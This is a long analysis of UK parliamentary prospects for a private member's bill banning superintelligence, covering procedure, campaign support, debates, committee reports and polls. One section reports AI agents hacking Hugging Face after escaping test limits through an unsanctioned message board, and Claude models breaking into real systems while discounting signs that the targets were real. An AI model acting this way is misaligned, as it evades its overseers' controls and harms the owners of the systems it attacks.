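A bill that survives second reading goes to a committee. Only one committee at a time considers private members' bills, unless ministers arrange a second, so bills may have to wait here too. If a bill involves new public spending, the committee can't examine its clauses until the Commons passes a money resolution, which only ministers can propose. ControlAI's draft would almost certainly need a money resolution, since it provides for inspections, a register of compute suppliers and regular emergency rehearsals.

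Ministers could therefore stop the ban even after MPs had voted for it. Theresa May's government stopped a bill on constituency boundaries in this way after it passed second reading in December 2017. The bill's sponsor was the Labour MP Afzal Khan. The bill's committee met dozens of times but could do little except debate whether to adjourn.

Opponents can talk the bill out again at report stage. Even so, more than half of the private members' bills that passed second reading and secured a committee date between 2010 and 2024 became law, according to the Institute for Government. Ministers had probably accepted most of those bills by that point, so the figure is a poor guide to the chances of a bill they oppose.

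### Sobel's bill since September

Stan reported that the bill's second reading was set for 13 November. That was the fourth of the 13 Fridays the Commons had fixed for this session, according to the order on Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026) page. But Sobel's bill is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) page lists for that day.

The agenda gives no reason and no new date. Sobel may have postponed the bill because its text wasn't ready, since a bill that Parliament hasn't printed can't get past second reading. If so, he probably lost little by the delay. A Liberal Democrat bill on homes and planning was first on the agenda, and 13 of the 22 bills belonged to Sir Christopher Chope, a Conservative with a long record of blocking other members' bills. Sobel's bill would probably have had no debate, and an objection from Chope or a whip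 would have stopped it at 2.30pm.

Sobel's chances fall after 4 December. Seven Fridays remain for private members' bills, the last on 19 March 2027, and only 15 January gives priority to second readings. From 29 January, the bills that have made the most progress go first. Private members' bills can't be carried over into the next session, as the Institute for Government explains, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, Sobel or an ally would have to start again.

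Forcing a vote this session could also backfire. A private member's bill can't reopen a question the Commons has already decided that session, so a defeat would rule out another attempt until the next one. Without a vote, Sobel can still say that MPs have never rejected a ban.

Sobel's supporters may have their best opportunity in the next ballot. This session's draw took place months before he introduced the bill, but ControlAI could ask every sympathetic backbencher to enter the next one. If 450 MPs entered and 40 of them were willing to sponsor a ban, there would be about a 48% chance of at least one of the 40 coming in the top seven, and about an 85% chance of at least one coming in the top 20. The numbers of MPs are illustrative, and a winner might prefer a modest bill that could pass. But a top-seven place would guarantee a proper debate on a Friday, which Sobel has so far lacked.

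### Lord Holmes's two AI bills

Peers have their own ballot for 25 bills and can introduce more after those. Unlike MPs, they must supply the full text at the start. Debates are easier to get in the Lords, because peers don't usually talk a bill out. Getting the bill through the Commons afterwards is harder, because an MP has to adopt it and find time for it, and other private members' bills normally go first.

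Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an authority that would coordinate AI regulation. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* page, he first introduced it in November 2023, and it had its second reading the following March. In April peers agreed to skip the committee stage, which they do when nobody wants to amend a bill. The bill completed its third reading on 10 May 2024 but had not started in the Commons when Parliament closed for a general election two weeks later.

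The election was bad luck, but the bill would probably have failed anyway because the Conservative government didn't want it. Labour was friendlier, and Holmes thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for supporting all the bill's principles (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2024).

Labour was in government when Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, but it got no further than first reading, even though the session ran for more than another year. In June 2026 he was still asking ministers about the case for a cross-sector AI bill, in a short debate recorded on Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) page. His proposal was much milder than a ban, and Labour had welcomed its principles in opposition, but the party didn't give the bill time once it controlled the timetable.

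### The assisted dying bills

Two recent bills to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives show what can happen to a backbench bill with almost every advantage. The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater came first in the ballot in 2024 and introduced her bill that October. Ministers stayed neutral, MPs had a free vote, and the Commons passed the bill in June 2025. But its majority fell from 55 at second reading to 23 at third, according to CMS's *A Matter of Life and Death* (2025).

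The bill then ran out of time in the Lords. Peers proposed more than 1,200 amendments and never reached a final vote (Bunn, *Assisted dying FAILS to become law*, 2026). The bill fell on 24 April 2026, after the Lords had "effectively talked it out" (Associated Press, *Bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales fails*, 2026). This was unusual, as the Institute for Government counted only 15 private members' bills that passed second reading but fell in the second House between 2010 and 2024.

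Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, came second in the next ballot and introduced an almost identical bill on 17 June 2026, according to Bone's *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (2026). The Parliament Acts can let a bill become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions, which was a reason to keep the text nearly unchanged. But MPs voted the bill down at second reading on 11 September, before it could reach the Lords, as the Associated Press reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). The vote was 286 to 270 after five hours of debate, according to Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*.

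That vote came three days after Sobel's speech. Leadbeater and Edwards had high ballot places, full debates and the support of hundreds of MPs. Sobel has none of these, and the government opposes his bill, whereas it left MPs to decide on theirs.

In one respect the comparison favours him. Assisted dying divides people over conscience and religion, and many MPs and peers worked hard to stop it. A superintelligence ban has no comparable opposition in Parliament yet, so it might pass fairly easily if ministers changed their minds. But they would probably take it over as a government bill, since the draft gives the home secretary wide powers and would need months of work by officials.

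Backbench bills have made bigger changes than this. In the 1960s, private members' bills legalised abortion, suspended the death penalty and decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales. Harold Wilson's government gave them extra time. Burnham could give Sobel extra time without endorsing the ban, but governments rarely do this now. They have tended instead to legislate on such questions themselves and give MPs a free vote, as David Cameron's coalition did on same-sex marriage.

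### Amending a government bill

Sobel's allies could avoid the queue for Friday debates by attaching a ban to a bill that ministers want to pass. Any MP or peer can propose an amendment, and Sobel has already tried this with his "kill switch". In the Commons, the chair decides which amendments to put to a vote, and the government's majority can defeat them. An amendment has better odds in the Lords, where no party has a majority and peers can usually insist on a vote on any relevant amendment.

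The amendment must be relevant to the bill, which rules out most current bills. In September 2026 peers were examining government bills on cyber security, financial services, the armed forces and railways, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). The closest fit is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects the networks and computer systems behind essential services and was carried over from the previous session (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 14th May 2026*, 2026). A power to shut down a data centre in an emergency might be relevant to that bill, but a criminal offence of developing superintelligence would probably fall outside its scope. The financial services bill might accommodate rules on how banks use AI, but those rules would not ban superintelligence.

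The government may introduce a wider bill. On 16 July a minister told peers that it was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" and linked the bill to the opportunities from AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page. That was four days before Burnham became prime minister, so he might change the plan. Ministers can also draft a bill narrowly to keep out amendments they don't want.

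If peers added a ban, the bill would return to the Commons, where ministers could ask their majority to remove the ban. The Lords could then give way, suggest a compromise or insist on the original amendment. If both Houses insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative, the whole bill normally falls. If the bill began in the Commons, ministers could use the Parliament Acts in the next session.

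Peers rarely insist on an amendment until the whole bill falls, because they would lose everything else in it and face the charge that an unelected House was defying an elected one. In 2025, for example, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, led repeated votes to make AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used. The Commons rejected each version of her amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and in June the Lords gave way. The final Act required ministers to publish reports on AI and copyright but put no disclosure duty on the companies. An amendment to ban superintelligence could well end similarly, with a promise of a review.

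### What Sobel's bill can achieve without passing

Some failed bills lead to a law soon afterwards. On 15 June 2018 Chope objected to a bill that would have made it a crime to take photographs up someone's skirt without consent. After an outcry, ministers brought in their own bill, which became law the following year. In February 2019 he blocked a bill to protect girls at risk of female genital mutilation, and the government took that over too. But ministers already agreed with the aims of both bills and only needed to find time for them, whereas they don't agree with Sobel's ban.

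A bill can also put pressure on ministers who disagree with it, as happened after a 1985 backbench bill to ban embryo research ran out of time. Sobel seems to have something like this in mind, as he wrote in PoliticsHome of compelling the government "to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". On the day he introduced the bill, ministers had to explain their position and, as Figueiredo reported, left room for narrower security measures, though they may have been planning those already. The bill also gave the campaign a detailed text to discuss. The pressure continued in November, when Ben Lake led a debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first of its kind.

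If ministers do turn those narrower measures into a bill, Sobel's supporters could propose the ban as an amendment. Ministers would find it much harder to word a bill about the security risks of frontier AI so that the amendment fell outside its scope.

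## Support for a ban among MPs, peers and the public

Sobel's supporters would need a Commons majority to add a ban to a government bill against ministers' wishes, and they are far short of one. Even if every voting opposition MP backed the ban, more than 80 Labour MPs would have to rebel. Only 70-odd people, from several parties, signed the September letter to Burnham, and some of them are peers. ControlAI's coalition is larger, but its members signed something milder.

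### What ControlAI's coalition signed

ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, mostly without an introduction. Its staff offered one-to-one briefings on extinction risk and then asked each politician to support a public statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. The group also gave the public tools for contacting politicians and journalists.

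ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but doesn't ask for a ban. Labour made that promise, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy, while a Conservative could sign to remind ministers that they hadn't kept it.

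More than 100 politicians had signed by December 2025, when Sobel wrote about the statement for LabourList. The total reached 125 on 5 May 2026, but growth was slow by the summer, and in July Sobel still put the total at more than 125 in his PoliticsHome article.

Not all of these people can vote on Sobel's bill. Of the 125 in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and the other 32 sat in devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About 46 or 47 were therefore MPs, which is 7% of the Commons. The share is nearer 9% without the 140 or so MPs who are ministers or ministers' parliamentary aides, since they can't easily sign a campaign statement that criticises the government.

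The influential signatories include four former ministers: Viscount Camrose, minister for AI in the last Conservative government; Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour defence secretary; Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative culture secretary; and Anneliese Dodds, who served under Starmer. Baroness Kidron, who led the Lords revolt on copyright, and Ben Lake also signed.

Politicians who meet ControlAI tend to sign. The Effective Altruism Forum article counts 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings. ControlAI's own report on its work up to January 2026 gives a lower rate, with more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and at least 110 in the coalition (ControlAI, 2026). Both rates are high for a small organisation with few contacts, but they are a poor guide to how the 600 or so MPs who haven't signed would respond, because politicians who already worry about AI are more likely to accept a meeting.

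### The letter asking for a ban

The letter of 11 September goes much further than the statement. It asks Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". Its signatories come from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and elsewhere.

Fifteen of them are former ministers, according to Stan. Robin Butler, who ran the civil service under Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair, also signed. So did the Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. McDonnell is the only one of these five who sits in the Commons.

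Stan doesn't say how many of the signatories are MPs, so the table assumes that they are split between the Commons and the Lords as evenly as the coalition is.

| | ControlAI's statement | Letter to Burnham |
|---|---|---|
| Date of count | 5 May 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Total names | 125 | More than 70 |
| MPs | About 46 or 47 | About 35, if half are MPs |
| Share of all MPs | 7% | About 5% |
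| Main request | Binding regulation | A ban and an international agreement |

Even if every signatory were an MP, the letter would represent only about 11% of the Commons. No serving ministers have signed it. They would have to resign or persuade Burnham to change the policy before they could support the bill publicly. But some signatories know how governments work and have little to gain from an eccentric cause, which makes the letter harder for ministers to dismiss.

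Campaigners sometimes conflate the two texts. In January 2026 Goldsmith told the Lords that numerous parliamentarians, many of them in the room, had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people know how to control it. If he meant ControlAI's coalition, he overstated what its members had signed.

Some people have moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. Foster, in the same debate as Goldsmith, asked only for the regulation that Labour had promised, but eight months later she signed the letter for a ban. It isn't clear how many members of the coalition have done the same, and ControlAI would need many more of them to do so before the bill had the 100 MPs needed to force a vote on a Friday.

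### Who accepts the risk of extinction

Parliament held several debates on the subject between December 2025 and February 2026, but none included a vote on a ban. On 10 December, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't vote on what they are debating (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He told MPs that advanced AI might "cause the end of our species". He wanted an AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to the technology, according to Westminster Brief.

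Peers used the strongest language. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and asked ministers to recognise publicly that it could cause extinction. He thought there might be only five years to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher and former president of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, agreed with almost all of this but feared that five years was optimistic. Goldsmith said "we would be mad to ignore" the dangers.

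These speakers relied heavily on other people's authority. Mohamed quoted the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Fairfax said that the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". That is reasonable for a legislator who can't assess the technical arguments, but it means that the speeches add little evidence of their own and that support could weaken if prominent researchers became less worried.

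The debates also overlap with the campaign. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, did the same when he opened a debate on an international moratorium on 29 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Mohamed had help from PauseAI, a group that wants to stop developers from building the most powerful models. ControlAI lists two Lords debates among the results of its work, so counting both the debates and the coalition would count some of the same support twice.

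Other speakers wanted action for different reasons. Kidron was more worried that the state would come to depend on a few American companies whose systems it could not inspect or stop using. She thought AI would escape human control because people had built systems that nobody was responsible for, not because it had suddenly become clever. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that the government had promised regulation and then stalled, which left businesses unsure what to prepare for. An Act that set clear duties for AI companies might satisfy both of them without a ban.

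Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, thought human-level AI was greatly overhyped. She said more and more experts believed large language models would never reach it, at least without a physical body. She spent most of her speech on a more immediate danger, that services would come to rely on AI and then fail in a power cut, and cited a recent blackout in Berlin that had hit four hospitals and 74 care homes.

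According to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, another peer told the Lords on 3 February that most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". The peer, who had co-founded a business group for AI, welcomed the government's light approach to regulation and asked how small British AI companies could win more public contracts. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was similar, at 2047. But many forecasters have since shortened their timelines, and a law would in any case need to be in place well before such machines arrived.

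### How ministers' answers changed

Ministers were at first noncommittal. In December 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the Westminster Hall debate that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had promised to legislate where needed but had not committed to an AI bill. When Hunt asked on 26 January about regulating superintelligence, Baroness Lloyd questioned the definition and assured him that AISI would watch for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", according to Westminster Brief. She said existing regulators would use its findings. Three days later she began her reply on the moratorium by describing how advanced AI could benefit science, public services and growth.

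The tone shifted slightly on 3 February, when Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who works closely with ControlAI, asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He did not say that the government shared their view.

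Goldsmith tried again on 11 September, the date of the letter he had signed, asking what the government was discussing with other countries about an international approach to regulating superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 28 September in an answer published on the UK Parliament website. He accepted that AI brought serious risks and described British cooperation with other countries on testing models, but did not mention a treaty or a ban.

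By December ministers were speaking differently about the danger. Two days after Burnham told MPs that AI might advance beyond human control, Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that Narayan had suggested he was worried about that possibility too. In May, Westminster Brief records, he had answered a question about responsible AI by listing existing policies: AISI, a British industry that checks AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. A minister who worries about extinction can still think a ban is the wrong remedy, but he can no longer tell Sobel's supporters that the danger is too speculative to discuss.

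### AI agents break into outside systems

Between those two sets of answers, in July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, often over many steps. Onwurah told Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that these agents had first got around the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

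There were other cases. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs about several incidents over the summer, including one that AISI had reported about its own work. People had given the agents tasks and left them for hours or days, and the agents had chosen methods that nobody expected. Anthropic's own review that month, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered four occasions on which its Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the targets were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

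By November Google DeepMind and Meta had also disclosed misbehaviour by their AI systems, and agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, according to Davies. None of the AI systems involved was a superintelligence. Most of the incidents seem to have required human error as well as reckless behaviour by a model, and better containment might have prevented them. They therefore support inspections and compulsory incident reports at least as strongly as they support a ban.

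In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) wrote at the end of July that politicians in London increasingly thought the answer was yes, and described Berger as leading the effort through ControlAI.

Warnings from inside the companies added to the pressure. Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk had made news shortly before the letter, and BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* linked the two. Some employees also resigned, including Jacob Coxon from Anthropic. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Commons committee that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to respond immediately afterwards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into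 AI security risks* (2026).

Before his debate in the Commons chamber on 19 November, Lake cited the break-ins and a warning from an engineer, apparently Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. The engineer had said that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within this decade. According to Davies, Lake planned to repeat his call for binding rules and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", and to ask ministers to seek international rules through the G20 presidency. Mansfield had expected the debate on 26 October, so the date had apparently moved.

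The summer's events probably explain the letter's timing better than its list of signatories. Sobel had argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in December 2025, and ControlAI had 125 supporters two months before the Hugging Face hack. The earlier attempt to give ministers a "kill switch" over data centres had attracted just over ten MPs. In September, by contrast, dozens of politicians were willing to put their names to a ban, days after the government itself had described AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions.

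### Two committees ask for regulation

Two select committees called for new AI laws in the autumn of 2026, but neither called for a ban on superintelligence in the summary of its report. Select committees are groups of backbenchers, usually from several parties, who investigate a subject and make recommendations that ministers don't have to accept.

Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out on 14 September, three days after the letter. The committee lists six MPs and six peers as members, of whom six are Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one a crossbencher. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a single regulator with power to punish companies. It also wants developers to be required to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, rather than leaving that responsibility to whoever uses their systems.

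The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report recommends banning some uses of AI, but not a level of capability. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) suggests considering bans on subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data, after a public consultation on the details. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Such a law might prohibit software that watches a worker's face for signs of anger, but a laboratory could still try to build superintelligence.

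In December 2025 members had heard the case for worrying about extinction from Professor Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people won't be able to control a superintelligence. But their inquiry had started five months earlier to examine whether existing law protects people from discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions they can't challenge. The committee agreed its report on 9 September, the day after Sobel introduced his bill. He either didn't try to add a ban at that late stage or couldn't persuade the others.

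The committee recommends requiring developers of some high-risk systems to obtain approval before they go ahead, which could come closer to a ban in practice. A regulator could then refuse a system that nobody knew how to control, provided the law treated loss of control as a human rights harm.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, dealt with frontier AI more directly. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British law. For instance, the government can't demand access to a model or stop a company from deploying one. Companies don't have to report incidents or prove that a model is safe before they release it, and whistle-blowers lack protection.

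For supporters of a ban, the most important gap is in the rules on what companies do before releasing a model. Byrne's committee wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models, along with containment that the state can enforce. Recursive self-improvement would happen before release, so these controls would partly overlap with the precursor rules in ControlAI's draft. But they would allow the work to continue under supervision, whereas the draft would make it punishable by prison.

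The committee also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention on AI safety. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention during its G20 presidency in 2027. It wants a convention partly because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the reach of British law. Sobel's bill calls for a treaty for the same reason.

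Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. Their report therefore suggests that support for regulation extends well beyond ControlAI's circle to backbenchers the government relies on. Ministers may find it easier to adopt Byrne's proposals than to keep refusing Sobel's. If they adopt Byrne's, some signatories of the letter could decide that is enough.

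Ministers had two months to answer Sobel's committee, but the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group has since joined others in writing to Burnham and Narayan to complain. The two-month period for responding to Byrne's report ends in January 2027.

### What British voters think

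The best-known British poll on a ban is almost two years old. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, as Perrigo (2025) reported for TIME in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation.

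ControlAI, which wanted a ban, paid for the survey, though YouGov is a reputable pollster and the sample was large enough. "Smarter-than-human" is also vaguer than the legal definition in ControlAI's later draft, so respondents may have imagined anything from a chatbot that beats them at chess to a robot taking over the world. Support might fall if the question mentioned lost investment, or that other countries would probably carry on developing the technology. It might equally have risen since the break-ins of 2026, which happened long after the poll.

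Research without a campaigning sponsor has also found public support for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Neither question was about superintelligence, so the survey supports Byrne's "power to stop" more directly than Sobel's ban.

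According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the Lords on 16 July 2026 that nine in ten of the British public clearly wanted mandatory standards for AI. The minister talked instead about investment in infrastructure and AI growth zones.

He could do so at little political risk, because a large majority in a poll doesn't mean that many people will base their vote on the issue. When Ipsos asks Britons each month to name the most important issues facing the country, without showing them a list, immigration, the economy and the health service usually come near the top. An MP who ignores constituents' views on superintelligence is unlikely to lose a seat over it, but a Labour MP who defies the whips on a government bill risks losing the chance of promotion and possibly membership of the parliamentary party.

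Public support does not guarantee that a backbench bill will pass. MPs rejected the assisted dying bill even though polls had for years found that most Britons supported a change in the law, often in larger proportions than the 60% in YouGov's survey on AI.

Public opinion could matter more to Burnham than to individual MPs. Polls suggest that regulating frontier AI would lose him little support among voters, and a ban might not be unpopular either. Letters from constituents also have some influence on undecided backbenchers, which is presumably why ControlAI makes them easy to send.

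## The frontier AI bill promised in 2024 and the growth policy that came first

Labour promised a law on powerful AI models in 2024. The party had the votes to pass it, and voters would probably have welcomed it, but two years later ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one. The promised law was Labour's own idea and much milder than Sobel's ban, so the reasons it never appeared are a good guide to how ministers would treat a ban.

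### What Labour meant by binding regulation

Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, according to LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). In a single sentence, quoted by Computer Weekly, the manifesto promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes but only binding regulation for the companies building the most powerful models.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition and technology secretary after the election, had already outlined possible rules requiring companies to tell the government before training a model above a certain level of capability, test it under independent oversight and keep it secure. In February 2024 he also proposed a statutory code requiring developers to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next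 UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* describes the same plan as putting the companies' voluntary safety commitments on a statutory footing.

All of this assumed that companies would keep building more powerful models. A developer that gave notice, ran its tests and handed over the results could have carried on, even if it was openly trying to build superintelligence.

The King's Speech of July 2024 promised requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Newspapers had predicted an AI bill, but the speech didn't name one, and the law firm Bird & Bird found no detail in the briefing notes. Labour still went further than Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which had said it would consider binding measures in certain circumstances but had no plans for them in the short term.

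### How the bill slipped

Kyle promised that month to consult "shortly" on regulating frontier AI. He had in mind a short bill about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It would have made companies hand over their models for government testing. In February 2025 he told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

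By June 2025 he had put the bill off for at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which relays a report in the Guardian, says he wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026. Also in June, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney asked in the Commons why the consultation was late. According to Westminster Brief, the minister hadn't heard the question and offered to write to her instead.

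In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to another department and made Liz Kendall technology secretary, with Narayan as AI minister. In December Kendall all but confirmed there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers hoped to deal with AI's harms through the Online Safety Act and were amending a policing bill to cover child sexual abuse material.

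Narayan hadn't ruled out new law, but he had no list of what it might need to cover. MPs had asked the previous government in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, and in February 2026 Onwurah asked him whether anyone had finished it. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis for AI as a whole, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The one gap he cited, which the government had acted on, was that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act.

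The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills but proposed no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, called the omission notable. The speech did include the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, known as regulatory sandboxes. The think tank Policy Connect wrote of the government's plans: "Sandboxes and growth zones are useful, but they are not a substitute." The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones warned that a successful sandbox trial could end with ministers permanently setting aside the relevant law.

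In the Lords on 4 June, Clement-Jones called the bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". The Conservative peer Lord Harper pressed Baroness Lloyd on why the government had dropped its plan for a law covering every sector. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, as Parallel Parliament records. That is a fair reason not to write one law for every use of AI, but Labour had promised a law only for a handful of developers, and she didn't explain what had happened to it. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden had asked when the consultation would begin, and Lloyd gave no date.

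Ministers were no more definite in July. On 8 July Narayan told MPs that legislating was "secondary to the outcome that we want", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). On 16 July, in an exchange on Westminster Brief, Lloyd told peers that the government would legislate where it needed to and preferred "context-specific regulation". When Burnham took office four days later, the bill had no text or timetable, and no minister was promising to introduce it.

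### What the government did for growth instead

While the bill was delayed, ministers announced a series of measures to attract AI companies. The first was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote its 50 recommendations, which covered computing capacity, skills and the use of AI in public services. Starmer agreed to take them all forward.

The plan created AI growth zones, places where the government speeds up planning permission and electricity connections for data centres. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the zones had attracted at least £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money. He mentioned sites in the north-east of England, Scotland, north and south Wales, and Culham in Oxfordshire. Much of that money is for buildings that don't exist yet, and Narayan said Britain had "not built very much compute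 at all".

In 2025 the government also signed agreements with three AI companies: Anthropic in February, the Canadian company Cohere in June and OpenAI in July. The agreements covered the use of the companies' models in public services, possible investment and cooperation with AISI. None of them obliged a company to submit a model for testing, which the bill would have made compulsory.

The largest announcement was the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and President Trump signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit. American companies pledged £31 billion alongside it, most of it from Microsoft. The Trump administration suspended the deal that December because it was unhappy with the wider trade talks.

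| Policy | Announced | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | £2 billion of public money in the 2025 spending review | 75% delivered by May 2026, according to Narayan |
| AI growth zones | January 2025 | At least £28 billion, nearly all private | Sites in England, Scotland and Wales by July 2026 |
| Agreements with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI | February to July 2025 | No fixed sum | Voluntary, so either side can walk away |
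| Technology Prosperity Deal | September 2025 | £31 billion in company pledges | Suspended in December 2025 and apparently still unfinished in February 2026 |

These sums overlap, because some of the American money is for data centres in the growth zones. The possible gain to the economy is larger than any of them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The committee calculates that this could be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after a decade.

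Much of Narayan's strategy could continue under a ban on superintelligence. He told MPs that the government wanted businesses to adopt AI and British companies to lead in a few areas such as chip design and drug discovery, and that it was not trying to spend large sums on its own frontier language model. Data centres that run existing models for hospitals and banks would still have customers under a ban. ControlAI's draft would allow any amount of compute, but its limits on improving precursor skills could hold back the models those customers want.

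### Advisers and ministers who joined the laboratories

Clifford had advised Sunak before he advised Starmer. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on high-risk science. He has since moved to Anthropic, and MPs have questioned the move. Anthropic has one of the three agreements with the government and is among the few companies the promised bill was meant to regulate.

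In 2025 Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, joined OpenAI. Alexander told the Lords in June 2026 that Sunak had warned the week before against Britain regulating first.

These links don't prove that a company stopped the bill. Sunak argued against rushing to regulate while he was prime minister, long before Anthropic hired him, and Clifford's plan recommended more support for AISI. The links matter more for what ministers hear every day, because advisers who invest in AI companies, or go on to work for them, will talk a lot about investment the government might lose. ControlAI, by contrast, had to get its meetings by writing to politicians who had never heard of it.

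### Whether growth displaced the bill

The best evidence that growth displaced the bill is an exchange in the Commons a week after the 2026 King's Speech. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" According to Westminster Brief, Narayan replied that the government had a clear strategy, the action plan, and had delivered 75% of it. Ministers had also begun to describe regulation as a growth policy. An October 2025 press release, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, announced AI Growth Labs, sandboxes meant to cut bureaucracy.

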